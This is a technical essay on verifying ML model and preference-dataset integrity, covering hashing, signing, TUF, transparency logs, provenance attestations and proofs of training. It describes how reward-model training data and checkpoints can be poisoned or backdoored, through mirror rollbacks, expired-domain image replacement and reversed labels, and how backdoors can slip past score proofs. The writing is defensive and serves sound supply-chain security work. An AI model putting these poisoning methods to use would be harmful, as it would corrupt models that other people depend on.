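On an ordinary disk, when the check runs matters more than how many processors it uses. Kliukovkin downloaded 140 gigabytes from local storage in 37 minutes. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing it after the download added 20 minutes, or 53%, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. He didn't measure the cost of checking signatures.

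A check during the download can't detect later changes on a shared disk. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) address this in *Sentry* by hashing models and datasets in the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) just before use. They report that this is up to 269 times as fast as hashing on an ordinary processor for models and 180 times as fast for datasets.

Part of that speed-up comes from the slow baseline. Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on an ordinary processor. At 32 bits per parameter that is about 6 gigabytes, whereas Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed 30 gigabytes in about a second by using many processors at once. Much of the gain may therefore come from hashing in parallel, which doesn't require a GPU. Sentry's more distinctive advantage is that it works with systems that load data straight into GPU memory, where a check on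 the main processor would mean sending the data there first.

Sentry also supports lattice hashing, which suits datasets that a training program shuffles. A function *h* turns each row *x* into a list of numbers, and the digest of a set of rows *S* is their sum:

$$\text{LtHash}(S) = \sum_{x \in S} h(x) \bmod q$$

The order of the rows doesn't affect the sum. Unlike with XOR, two copies of a row don't cancel out. If two datasets have no rows in common, the digest of the combined set is the sum of their digests. A team that mixes preference data from two publishers could therefore check the mixture against the sum of their separately signed digests.

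Spoczynski and Melara (2025), of Intel, make a similar case in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They estimate that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor can take several minutes, and they want to remove the gap between checking a model and running it. Their design would eventually use hardware to prove that nobody had tampered with the check, but this relies on Intel features that they say are not yet available.

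For a team that verifies each download once, hashing during the transfer is simpler and adds almost no overhead. GPU methods make more sense for repeated checks of very large models. Preference datasets are usually small enough that either method takes seconds.

### How many publishers sign

NVIDIA announced in July 2025 that it had been signing all the models it publishes in the NGC catalogue since March, but did not say how many there were. An undated description of NVIDIA's security practices says only that the company has "started signing" models in the catalogue and eventually aims to cover them all. This description may be older, or it may include models from other publishers. Users can check whether a model has a signed version with the catalogue's command-line tool.

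Signing a model doesn't ensure that anyone checks the signature. NVIDIA's software for running models, NIM, compares checksums automatically, but users have to verify signatures themselves, according to the company's *Model Signature Verification*. Kliukovkin likewise found in July 2026 that people still had to check signatures manually when putting models into service.

On Hugging Face, signing was rare and often went wrong. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite two earlier studies showing that fewer than 2% of models used the hub's commit signing. One of these was the 2024 comparison by Schorlemmer and colleagues, which also measured how many of the existing signatures were good:

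| Registry | What it hosts | Good signatures, as a share of all signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Hub | Container images | 100% |
| Maven Central | Java packages | 68.5% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 50.2% |
| Hugging Face | Models | 20.2% |

If the 2% and the 20.2% applied to the same models, only about 0.4% of models on Hugging Face would have had a usable signature. Signatures failed for mundane reasons, such as expired keys or public keys that nobody could find. PyPI dropped support for its old signatures in 2023, partly because users couldn't verify many of them.

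Schorlemmer and colleagues also looked at what persuades people to sign. Maven Central requires signatures, and nearly all its packages have them. Docker Hub provides dedicated tools, and its signatures were all good. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on signing. These comparisons assume that publishers behave similarly on all four registries, but it is doubtful that Java developers and machine learning researchers do. Still, the differences are large and support Meiklejohn and colleagues' view that hubs should take the lead. In 2025 Meiklejohn's team was working with Kaggle, another hub, to build signing into its uploads.

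The 2024 figures predate OpenSSF's tool, and there seems to be no newer count for Hugging Face. Low adoption also weakens the protection of signed models, because as long as most downloads are unsigned, few users will be suspicious when a mirror has removed a signature.

It is unclear whether any widely used preference dataset is signed by its publisher. Both launch announcements from April 2025, by Sigstore and by Maruseac and colleagues, describe signing datasets as a later extension, and NVIDIA's announcement covers only models. The format does support datasets, since the June 2025 introduction lists them among the files a signature can cover.

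### Proofs about training data

The company in Shanghai may also want to know whether a particular row was in a reward model's training data, which a signature on the weights can't show. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that trainers publish a short commitment to their training data, so that they can later prove that a row was or wasn't included without revealing the other rows.

The method uses a verifiable random function (VRF). For each input, this function has a single random-looking output, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check with a proof. For each row *D*, the trainer computes

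$$d = H(\text{VRF}_{sk}(D)), \qquad h = H(D, r)$$

where *r* is a fresh random number. The trainer stores *h* at position *d* in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. To answer a question about a row, the trainer proves which position belongs to it, then proves that the position is either occupied or empty. Each row has only one possible position, so the trainer can't hide a row by pointing to an empty position elsewhere. The random-looking positions and the random numbers prevent the proof from revealing neighbouring rows.

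In tests with existing software, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and generating or checking each proof took tens of microseconds. A trainer could show in about a second that a reward model's committed data contained none of the roughly 5,000 Skywork pairs that overlapped with RewardBench.

However, the trainer might have used different data from the data the commitment covers. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are meaningful only if the commitment is accurate. Existing methods for proving which data was used in training either require the verifier to see the whole dataset or take too many resources for large models. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest showing the data to a trusted party such as a regulator, or creating the commitment inside secure hardware during training, but leave both to future work.

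The proofs also apply only to exact rows. If the trainer removes the space from " blue." before training, the row changes, and the trainer can truthfully prove that the original was absent. When the training data is an open preference dataset, anyone can also search the published rows for near copies.

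## The right version: old copies, withdrawn copies and different copies for different users

A dataset's signature stays valid after the publisher finds a fault in the data. Suppose the university group discovers that version 1.0 of its preference dataset has 600 reversed labels, and releases version 1.1 to correct them. Both versions pass the digest and signature checks, so a mirror operator who wants the company in Shanghai to train on the reversed labels can simply send it version 1.0 unaltered.

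In a rollback, the operator serves an old version to someone who asks for the current one. The company trains on 1.1 in June, but when it sets up a new machine in July, it receives 1.0. In a freeze, the operator withholds updates. The company downloaded 1.0 before the correction and checks for a new version every week, but the mirror keeps listing 1.0 as the latest.

In a split view, different users receive different copies under the same name. An auditor who downloads "version 1.1" gets the corrected labels, while the company gets a version 1.1 whose labels are still reversed. If the company checks signatures, a mirror operator can't do this alone, because somebody with the group's private key has to sign both copies.

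Rollbacks and freezes are easy on a mirror that works through `HF_ENDPOINT`, since the client also asks the mirror which revision is the latest.

### A fictitious company's Linux mirrors

For decades, Linux users have relied on mirrors run by volunteers, which host copies of a distribution's software packages. A program called a package manager downloads and installs them. Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008) studied ten package managers in *A Look In the Mirror* and found that a malicious mirror could exploit every one.

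To see how hard it was to run such a mirror, the researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, with its own website and a fictitious administrator. They rented a server for $200 a month, copied packages from existing mirrors and applied to Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE, which all listed them as an official mirror. *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) adds that the most any distribution required was an email. Thousands of computers, including some in governments and armed forces, then downloaded from the mirrors. The researchers sent these users only correct copies and tested the attacks on their own machines.

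They used 13 days of requests to the CentOS mirror to estimate how many clients a malicious operator could have taken over. The imagined operator has no signing key, but knows how to exploit 25 outdated package versions. The result depends on what the distribution signs:

| Protection | What the operator can serve | Clients compromised in 13 days |
|---|---|---|
| No signatures, or signatures only on individual packages | Any file, or any old package added to an installation | About 3,500 |
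| Signed descriptions of each package, in separate files | Any mixture of old versions | Up to about 900 |
| One signed list covering all packages | Old versions that were current on the same day | Under 500 |
| One signed list, with checks on its age | Current packages only | None |

These figures are rough. Cappos and colleagues picked the 25 versions at random, whereas an attacker would concentrate on popular packages. On the other hand, most package managers won't replace an installed package with an older one, so old versions mainly threaten new installations, and the logs didn't show which requests were new installations. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, and it supports signing one manifest for a whole dataset instead of signing each file.

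Linux distributions checked that their mirrors were up to date, but a mirror's operator could recognise the checking server and send current files only to it. openSUSE had a better arrangement, in which it served the lists of packages and digests itself and left only the packages to the mirrors. A team can similarly take files from a mirror and digests from the hub.

The researchers reported the flaws to the distributions before publishing, but repairs were slow. By February 2009, according to Samuel and Cappos, Fedora's package manager could use a signed list, though Fedora had not committed to providing one. openSUSE had promised that its next release would protect against rollbacks and freezes. Debian had begun work that wasn't yet usable, and Gentoo was still planning. Fedora also appeared set to keep a feature that let a mirror's administrator claim a range of internet addresses, which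 an attacker could use to target a single organisation.

### Version numbers and expiry dates

Samuel and Cappos went on to help design The Update Framework (TUF), a scheme for signing lists of files so that old lists stop working. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file. On 1 June, the university group's files might look like this:

| Role | What its file states | Version | Expires |
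|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys may sign for each role | 1 | In a year |
| Targets | The digest of dataset 1.0 | 4 | 1 September |
| Snapshot | Targets is at version 4 | 4 | 8 June |
| Timestamp | Snapshot is at version 4 | 151 | 4 June |

As The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains, every file has an expiry date, and clients can refuse files older than those they have already seen. The group's server signs a new timestamp every day, valid for three days. The company downloads everything through a mirror whose operator turns hostile on 4 June:

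- **3 June.** The group releases dataset 1.1. It signs targets 5, snapshot 5 and timestamp 153.
- **4 June, morning.** The company's client fetches timestamp 154, follows it to snapshot 5 and targets 5, and downloads dataset 1.1.
- **4 June, evening.** The mirror sends timestamp 152, which leads to dataset 1.0. It is valid until 5 June, but the client has already seen 154 and rejects it. The rollback fails.
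- **8 June.** The mirror has sent timestamp 154 every day since the 4th. It expired on the 7th, so the client reports an error. The freeze lasted three days.
- **9 June.** The mirror sends the current timestamp and snapshot together with targets 4. Snapshot 5 requires targets 5, so the client rejects the mixture.

Having separate keys limits the damage if one is stolen. The timestamp key has to be on a server that signs every day, where an intruder might steal it. With that key alone, the intruder could prolong a freeze until the snapshot expired, but couldn't approve a different dataset. The group would then use its root key, which it can keep offline, to name a replacement for the stolen key.

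A new training machine has no record of earlier version numbers, so it relies entirely on the expiry dates and its own clock. TUF also requires somebody to keep signing. If the university group's funding ends and its server stops, users can't tell an abandoned dataset from a frozen one. A hub is better placed than a research group to run such a service, but would have to run it for millions of repositories.

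The Rust programming language project faces the same problem of scale. One of the goals it accepted for 2026, *Implement Verifiable Mirroring Prototype*, is to copy its releases and packages to mirrors at other cloud providers and use TUF to check the copies. The checks will run on the servers first, and experimental support in users' tools will follow. The developers want to test Merkle trees, with TUF protecting only the roots. The plan rules out listing every package version in TUF because the registry has about 250,000 artifacts and receives three to five updates a minute.

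### Transparency logs

TUF doesn't prevent someone who holds the signing keys from giving different users different versions. That person could sign two different files called targets 5, one for the auditor and one for the company. A transparency log counters this by putting every signed statement on a public list, where everyone can see the version meant for the company. Sigstore keeps such a log of signatures.

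The entries could have the form (name, version, digest), and the log's operator arranges them in a Merkle tree and signs its root. Before accepting a dataset, the client demands an inclusion proof, the short list of digests that connects an entry to the root. It has one digest for each level of the tree, so for a billion entries it has about

$$\lceil \log_2 10^9 \rceil = 30$$

digests of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes in all. A second kind of proof, of similar size, shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. A client that remembers yesterday's root can therefore detect a deletion without downloading the log.

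The operator could still keep two logs, one for the company and one for everybody else. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes the current remedy, in which independent organisations called witnesses countersign each root after checking that it extends the last one they saw. His example requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two such pairs share a witness, so the operator could get two conflicting logs approved only if that witness signed both. If clients accept 3 signatures out of 10, whoever monitors the log has to see at least 8 to guarantee that the two sets share a witness.

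Logs are also useful only if somebody reads them, and in the example only the university group knows which versions of its dataset it meant to release. Valsorda points out that an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest one for that name. A mirror could send dataset 1.0 with a valid proof, so a log doesn't replace expiry dates.

### Go's checksum database

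The programming language Go has a log of this kind that protects ordinary downloads by default. Go projects already had a file called `go.sum`, which recorded the digest of each module (a package of code) after the first download so that Go could detect later changes, but nothing checked the first download. Cox and Valsorda (2019) therefore proposed a public log, run by Google's Go team, that in effect serves one `go.sum` for all public modules.

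Cox and Valsorda define a correct download as the same code everyone else downloads for that version. Under this definition, module authors need no keys, and even they can't change a version after release. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations vouch for each module instead of using a log. They rejected the idea because it would cost more and because an attacker who took over a majority of the organisations could use them against selected victims without anyone noticing. With a log, an attacker who shows a victim a false version must keep showing that victim the false log forever. If the victim's client receives the real log even once, its checks will fail and leave proof of the deception.

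A module mirror may pass on the database's answers, which saves a direct connection. The database signs its roots, so the mirror shouldn't be able to change anything, but in 2026 researchers reported flaws in the client software that let a malicious mirror do so. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4984* (2026), a security advisory from May, the client accepted a module if the database's response contained no entry for it, although the 2019 design required the client to stop the download in that case. A mirror could therefore serve an altered module along with an empty answer. In August, the Go Security team's *Vulnerabilities in golang.org/x/mod* (2026) announced fixes for two more flaws. One let a malicious mirror forge parts of the Merkle tree, and the other required a malicious database as well. Go has fixed all three flaws, but they were present for years in a widely used system. This is a reason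 to test a checker with missing and unrelated answers as well as wrong ones.

Go's mirror, working as intended, has also preserved a malicious module. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) describes a module called `boltdb-go/bolt`, whose name imitates `boltdb/bolt`, a database that 8,367 other packages depend on. The imitation contained an ordinary software backdoor that gave the attacker control of the user's computer. Go's mirror stored a copy in November 2021. The attacker then changed the version label in the public repository to point to clean code.

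For more than three years, anyone who reviewed the repository saw harmless code, while Go's standard tools downloaded the malicious copy from the mirror. The checksum database didn't raise an alarm because everyone who used it received the same file, which meets Cox and Valsorda's definition of correct. A mirror that followed changed labels would have replaced this bad version with a good one, but it would replace good versions with bad ones in the same way. Boychenko regards fixed versions as a net benefit to security, which seems right. Somebody still has to inspect a version, but a log makes that worthwhile because the findings apply to every user's copy.

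The same mistake is easy to make with preference data, for example by browsing a dataset on the hub's website and then training on a copy from a mirror or an old cache.

### Datasets that are lists of web addresses

To avoid storage costs and copyright problems, the publishers of many image datasets release only a list of web addresses and captions, and users download the images themselves. Users can check the list against its digest, but the digest doesn't cover the images that the addresses return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call an attack that exploits this gap "split-view poisoning", because the user sees something different from what the publisher saw.

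Anyone can buy an internet domain name after it expires. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten popular datasets and found that between 0.29% and 6.48% of each dataset's images were on expired domains. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Newly released datasets were vulnerable too, because domains can expire while the data is being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

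The researchers bought some of the domains and recorded who requested images, returning only "not found" errors. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. They searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

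One defense against replaced images is to publish a SHA-256 digest for each image and discard any download that doesn't match. This blocks every replaced image but also discards many harmless ones, because websites resize and recompress their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those had the original bytes, so a strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. Perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar values, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes.

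Six of the ten datasets have since added SHA-256 digests, and Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download program an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had none. Publishing digests also isn't enough if download software doesn't check them. Two older face datasets already included digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

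A preference dataset has this weakness if people made its comparisons between descriptions of linked images, and its publisher should either include the images or list their digests. Datasets whose files contain the full text of every prompt and answer are not affected.

Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many language datasets use. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do preserves it. They estimated that a well-timed attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot, if nobody blocked the attacker's account. They recommended holding each snapshot back and applying later corrections before release. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits from 50% to 90%.

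### How mirrors learn of a withdrawal

When a publisher withdraws a dataset, the hub can delete its own copy but not the copies on other people's servers. Most evidence on how long such copies last comes from PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, which removes malicious packages once someone reports them. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that mirrors receive no formal notice of a removal, and found over 1,000 malicious packages still available on PyPI mirrors. Tsinghua University's mirror had 781, Tencent's had 168 and Alibaba's had one. The operators confirmed the findings. The range suggests that removed packages persist because of how operators run their mirrors, and that this is avoidable.

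One reason mirrors keep withdrawn packages is that some copying tools fetch new packages from the registry without passing on deletions, according to *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023). The paper also reports that 72% of malicious packages persisted long after their discovery. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) relied on this persistence, searching 23 mirrors of three registries for malware samples that the registries had already deleted.

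There seems to be no similar count for mirrors of model hubs. The problem may be worse there, because a registry removes malware urgently and publicly, while a research group that finds bad labels may only upload a new version and edit the description. Nothing prompts a mirror that stores files when users request them to check for the new version or the edited description.

Deleting a file also doesn't tell users why it is gone. The publisher may have found a fault, closed the account or moved the repository. Deletion also prevents other researchers from reproducing earlier results. An explicit notice avoids both problems. Under TUF, the university group could drop dataset 1.0 from its next targets file, and clients would refuse it even if every mirror still had a copy. Go keeps a public list of known problems, though its warnings reach only people who check it. Go's *Vulnerability Report*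 (2025) on the imitation BoltDB module appeared the day after Boychenko's article and marks all versions of the module as affected.

### Pinning and missed corrections

A team that pins an exact digest is safe from all three attacks for as long as it uses that digest, because any older, newer or specially made file that the mirror substitutes will cause a mismatch. The team is still at risk when it chooses what to pin. If it asks the mirror for the latest version, it may pin a rolled-back copy, which will then pass every later check. It should get the revision and digest from the hub, preferably over a second network connection too, and read the publisher's page for known faults.

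Pinning a label such as "v1.3.1" is much weaker because whoever controls the repository can move the label to other files, as the BoltDB case shows.

The drawback of pinning is that users don't get corrections. A team that pinned UltraFeedback in November 2023 would still be training on the faulty scores that the dataset's maintainers corrected in December. The cache makes this worse, because a script that specifies a full revision identifier keeps working from the cached copy even if the publisher has deleted that revision. Without the cache, the download would fail and somebody would investigate.

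A team that always uses the latest version receives each correction immediately, but it also receives anything an intruder uploads to the publisher's account. Pinning a fixed version is the better default for training data. Other people can usually find and describe a fault in an old version, whereas a silent change may go unnoticed until after the training run, and the team may not even know which version it used.

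The team can recover most of what it loses by checking for new versions on a schedule, say once a month and before every large training run. It should check the hub, since a frozen mirror would show no changes. Sorted row digests make a new version quicker to review. When Skywork removed its roughly 5,000 overlapping pairs, a comparison of the two versions would have listed exactly those rows, and a reviewer could have confirmed that nothing else had changed before moving the pin. If the comparison shows 300 rows where chosen and rejected are swapped, and the publisher hasn't explained the change, the team can keep the old pin and ask the publisher about it.

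## How an artifact was made: provenance attestations

Suppose the company in Shanghai has confirmed that its reward model is the university group's current release and that every byte is intact. These checks don't tie the weights to the preference dataset named on the model's page, but an attestation can.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software during build and distribution. SLSA's *Software attestations* defines an attestation as an authenticated statement about one or more artifacts. A bare signature on a file conveys a single fact, such as "we published this" or "this passed our tests", and the signer and verifier have to agree beforehand which fact it is. An attestation includes the claim explicitly, so the signature only has to show who made the claim. In a provenance attestation, the claim is that a named builder made the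 artifact from specific inputs with specific settings.

In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends a "claimant model" for provenance attestations. Users first decide whose claims they will believe, then check the signature and accept the content. The signature doesn't prevent false claims, but it lets users trace one to its claimant, whom they then trust less in future.

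### From software builds to training runs

Most designs use a format from in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software supply chain. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject (the artifacts and their digests), a predicate (the claim) and a label for the type of claim. A verifier matches the subject by digest alone, so a renamed file still matches. If the statement lists several digests for one file, a single match is enough. A verifier that accepts MD5 could therefore apply a clean checkpoint's attestation to a backdoored one that its publisher built to have the same MD5 digest.

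SLSA uses this format for provenance and grades how hard the result is to fake. SLSA's *Build* sets out the levels:

| Level | What it requires | What forging the provenance takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There is no provenance to forge |
| 1 | Provenance exists, perhaps incomplete or unsigned | Almost no effort |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs it | A deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one |
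| 3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing key away from the user's own build steps | Exploiting a flaw that is beyond most attackers |

If a student's training script writes its own record on a lab workstation, that record reaches level 1 at best, even if the student signs it.

Google proposed in 2023 to treat training as a build and training data as a dependency, and argued that SLSA needed no special extensions for machine learning. The comparison works better for some parts than for others:

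| In a software build | In a training run | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Source: material that people wrote or reviewed | The training script and its settings | Good |
| Dependency: a package that the build uses | The preference dataset and the base model | Fair, since a digest identifies the data but doesn't describe it |
| Build platform | The training cluster and the software that runs its jobs | Poor in 2023, when Google recommended existing platforms only for training without GPUs or similar chips |
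| Output | The checkpoint | Good, if the digest covers every file |

Provenance attestations have no good equivalent for human judgement. SLSA traces an artifact back only as far as material that people wrote or reviewed. A second person can review each code change, but a preference dataset may contain 60,000 individual judgements, many of them debatable. Knowing which file they came from reveals little about whether they are honest.

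Model training is also harder to verify by repetition than a software build. Many programs are bit-for-bit identical when built twice, so a second platform can confirm the first one's work. Training on GPUs often gives slightly different weights each time, partly because the hardware may add numbers in a different order.

The list of dependencies may also be incomplete. SLSA requires only a "best effort" to make it complete, even at level 3, and its provenance format doesn't directly record traffic between a build and the platform's caches. If a training platform took a digest from a file's name in Hugging Face's cache without hashing the file, it could list the publisher's digest while the training run reads altered data.

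### A preference dataset and the reward model trained on it

The university group's attestation for version 1.1 of its dataset might look like this in simplified form, with invented and shortened digests:

```
subject:       preferences-1.1.parquet         7f3a…
claim type:    build provenance
parameters:    4 answers per prompt; drop pairs rated equal
dependencies:  prompts.jsonl                   c02e…
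               response model A (manifest)     91b7…
               response model B (manifest)     4d60…
               human labels, batch 1           e8a5…
               human labels, batch 2           0b9f…
               AI judge (manifest)             5cc1…
               filter.py                       a37d…
builder:       university data platform
```

Two models answered each prompt. People compared some of the answers, and a third model, the AI judge, compared the rest. A script then filtered the pairs. If the judge is a commercial model that the group reaches over the internet, the group can't hash its weights. It can record only the provider's name for the model and the date, which are much weaker evidence than a hash.

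The reward model has its own attestation:

```
subject:       reward-model (manifest)         d41c…
claim type:    build provenance
parameters:    1 pass over the data; seed 17
dependencies:  preferences-1.1.parquet         7f3a…
               base model (manifest)           2e88…
               train.py                        b650…
builder:       university GPU cluster
```

The company computes the digest of its reward model's manifest, `d41c…`, and uses it to find the second statement. That statement includes the digest `7f3a…`, which leads to the dataset's statement, and from there to the prompts and labels. SLSA's format records an input's identity and download location in separate fields, so the record can also show that the prompts came through a mirror.

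This chain is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the group learns in September that a contractor deliberately reversed the labels in batch 2, anyone can search for `0b9f…` to find the affected datasets, then search for those datasets' digests to find the reward models trained on them. Maruseac (2025), in *From Model to Trust*, says one goal of OpenSSF's signing work is to determine which models were trained on a poisoned dataset before anyone deploys them. The search stops wherever someone trained a model without publishing a statement.

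Smaller batches make such a recall less wasteful, because if each annotator has a separate batch, the group can drop one person's rows and keep the others. The literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes LIFEDATA, a system that stores versions of a dataset with its annotation history and information about the annotators. A public record could use pseudonyms for the annotators.

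### Bills of materials and lifecycle records

A bill of materials lists what an artifact contains. SLSA compares this list to the ingredients on a food label, and its own rules to the safety standards that make the label believable. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets as well as software. Much of the information in a bill of materials can be second-hand. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved. For example, a training set's name copied from a model's page should be marked "declared".

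*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) objects that CycloneDX and SPDX document a model's history without cryptographic verification. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a way to add it, by bundling a CycloneDX list with signatures and scan reports and attaching signed in-toto statements about the data, code, software environment and training settings. A gate would then allow, quarantine or block each artifact before it enters a trusted environment. Artifacts with insufficient evidence would be quarantined, which is sensible when so few publishers provide any. The paper presents a position and a test plan, so there are no measurements yet of how many attacks the gate would stop.

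Sharif's own proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this version expired on 2 October 2026. It describes a chain of signed records, each containing the digest of the previous one. The chain runs from the training data through the weights and any lower-precision copy to the deployed model and its individual answers.

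The record for the training data contains the root of a Merkle tree over all the documents. The sample record also states that all the data is licensed and that a search for statistical outliers flagged no poisoned documents, but only the issuer vouches for these claims. Even a truthful "0 flagged" would be weak evidence, because most such searches failed in Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests. The trainer may also have used different data from what the record covers, as with the commitments that Meiklejohn and colleagues proposed. The only link between the data and the weights is the trainer's own assertion, made by putting the data record's digest into the record for the weights.

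CoSAI expects organisations to adopt such records in three steps: signing a model's files, linking each model's signature to those of its dependencies, and publishing structured attestations that automatic policies can check. It also recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model before publication.

Adoption is still mostly at the first step. OpenSSF (2025) announced plans in June to add training data sources to its signature format, and in September CoSAI still listed signed provenance as a feature for future releases of the tool. Sun and Evans (2026), of Dell, told an OpenSSF conference in October that models remained outside established provenance frameworks. They also presented a working pipeline, built from existing components, that detects unverified or out-of-order stages.

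### Trusted hardware

An ordinary provenance record is only as reliable as the machine that writes it. A trusted execution environment is a processor feature that isolates a program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including the operator's own software. The processor hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that a verifier can trace to the manufacturer. The verifier compares this hash with the hash of the software it expects. This process is called remote attestation. It describes a running machine, whereas an in-toto attestation describes an artifact.

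*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines the two. This Intel Labs design places a recording program next to each stage of a pipeline. The program hashes every input and output, and the pipeline's code runs in a trusted execution environment. When a stage ends, the program signs the record with a key generated inside that environment and sends the signed record to a transparency log. Each record contains the digests of its inputs' records, so a verifier can follow the chain back as far as its policy requires.

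Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning BERT (an older language model) and a model that ranks search results. The second test is quite close to reward modelling, since each training example had a query with one good and one bad text. Its base models were Gemma-2B and MiniCPM-2B, with about 2 billion parameters each. The prototype made training less than 8% longer in all cases. Storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half compared with an unoptimised version of the system. These figures are preliminary but in line with a study by Chrapek and colleagues, cited in the Atlas paper, which found a slowdown of less than 10% for models such as Llama 2 in Intel's protected environments.

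The prototype's main weakness is that its hardware protection covers the CPU but not the GPU, where most language models train. Later in 2025, Spoczynski and Melara wrote that the field still lacked efficient ways to cryptographically link attestations about training data to the resulting models.

Atlas also excludes physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. This exclusion is awkward because the design treats the company that runs the machines as a possible attacker, and that company has physical access to them.

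Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that trusted hardware alone can't establish which data a trainer used. This is true if the hardware confirms only which software ran. If the software hashes all its inputs, as in Atlas, the record covers the data too, but someone then has to review the software to confirm that it hashes exactly what it trains on.

### Proofs of training

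A trainer can also let others check the training itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) considers a trainer who hands over the dataset, the training settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The verifier could repeat the whole run and compare the results, but *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that this would take as much computation as the original training. The verifier can instead repeat the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and reject the trainer's claim if any result differs too much from the saved checkpoint.

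If *f* of *N* segments are false and the verifier repeats *q* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

$$1 - \binom{N-f}{q}\Big/\binom{N}{q}$$

With 100 segments and 5 checks, a trainer who falsified 20 segments would have a 68% chance of being caught, but one who falsified a single segment would have only a 5% chance. In a preference dataset of 42,500 rows, one segment has 425 rows, more than the 212 altered rows that weakened Rando and Tramèr's reward models. They spread those rows at random, so the same number in one segment might be less effective.

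*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes another way to cheat, in which a developer trains on private data and then presents the resulting weights as the starting point. If the model was supposedly trained from scratch, the verifier has to check that the initial weights look random. A reward model usually starts from a published base model, so the verifier can compare the starting weights' digest with the published one. Open weights and an open dataset also remove the worry that verification exposes trade secrets.

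Zero-knowledge proofs address that worry for private models. They let a trainer prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data or weights, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat it. However, the proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days.

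Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by having the trainer prove a model's test score instead. The trainer first commits to a checkpoint, so that it can't change later. An auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. The proof doesn't cover how the trainer produced the weights or from which data. If the auditor's texts don't contain a backdoor's trigger, a backdoored model can pass with a valid proof.

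| Method | What it establishes | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | The recorded software ran on inputs with the recorded digests | BERT and rankers built on 2-billion-parameter models | Under 8% more training time |
| Kaizen | Each training step was correct | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Each step was correct and used the committed dataset | Language models, training small added weights (LoRA) | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
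| zkLLMPoT | A fixed checkpoint gets a certain score | Models with up to 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds at that size, for the main operations only |

Akgül and colleagues' figures for Verifiable Fine-Tuning, reported for 2,048 tokens, look surprisingly good next to Kaizen's. If each step processes that many tokens, training on 60,000 preference pairs of 500 tokens each would take nearly 15,000 steps and three to five days of proving. LoRA reduces the work, but each step still has to run the whole model. A year later, Liang and colleagues still called it impractical to prove every backward pass (the part of a step that computes the weight changes) for large language models. A team shouldn't plan around the faster result until others reproduce it.

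For an open reward model, repeating some of the training is probably the better choice. It needs no new cryptography, and the auditor can decide how much to spend.

### Whether attested provenance makes an artifact trustworthy

A provenance attestation justifies trusting an artifact only if the record is true and complete, every input is sound, and the people who produced the inputs are honest. Signatures, levels and hardware mostly help with the first condition.

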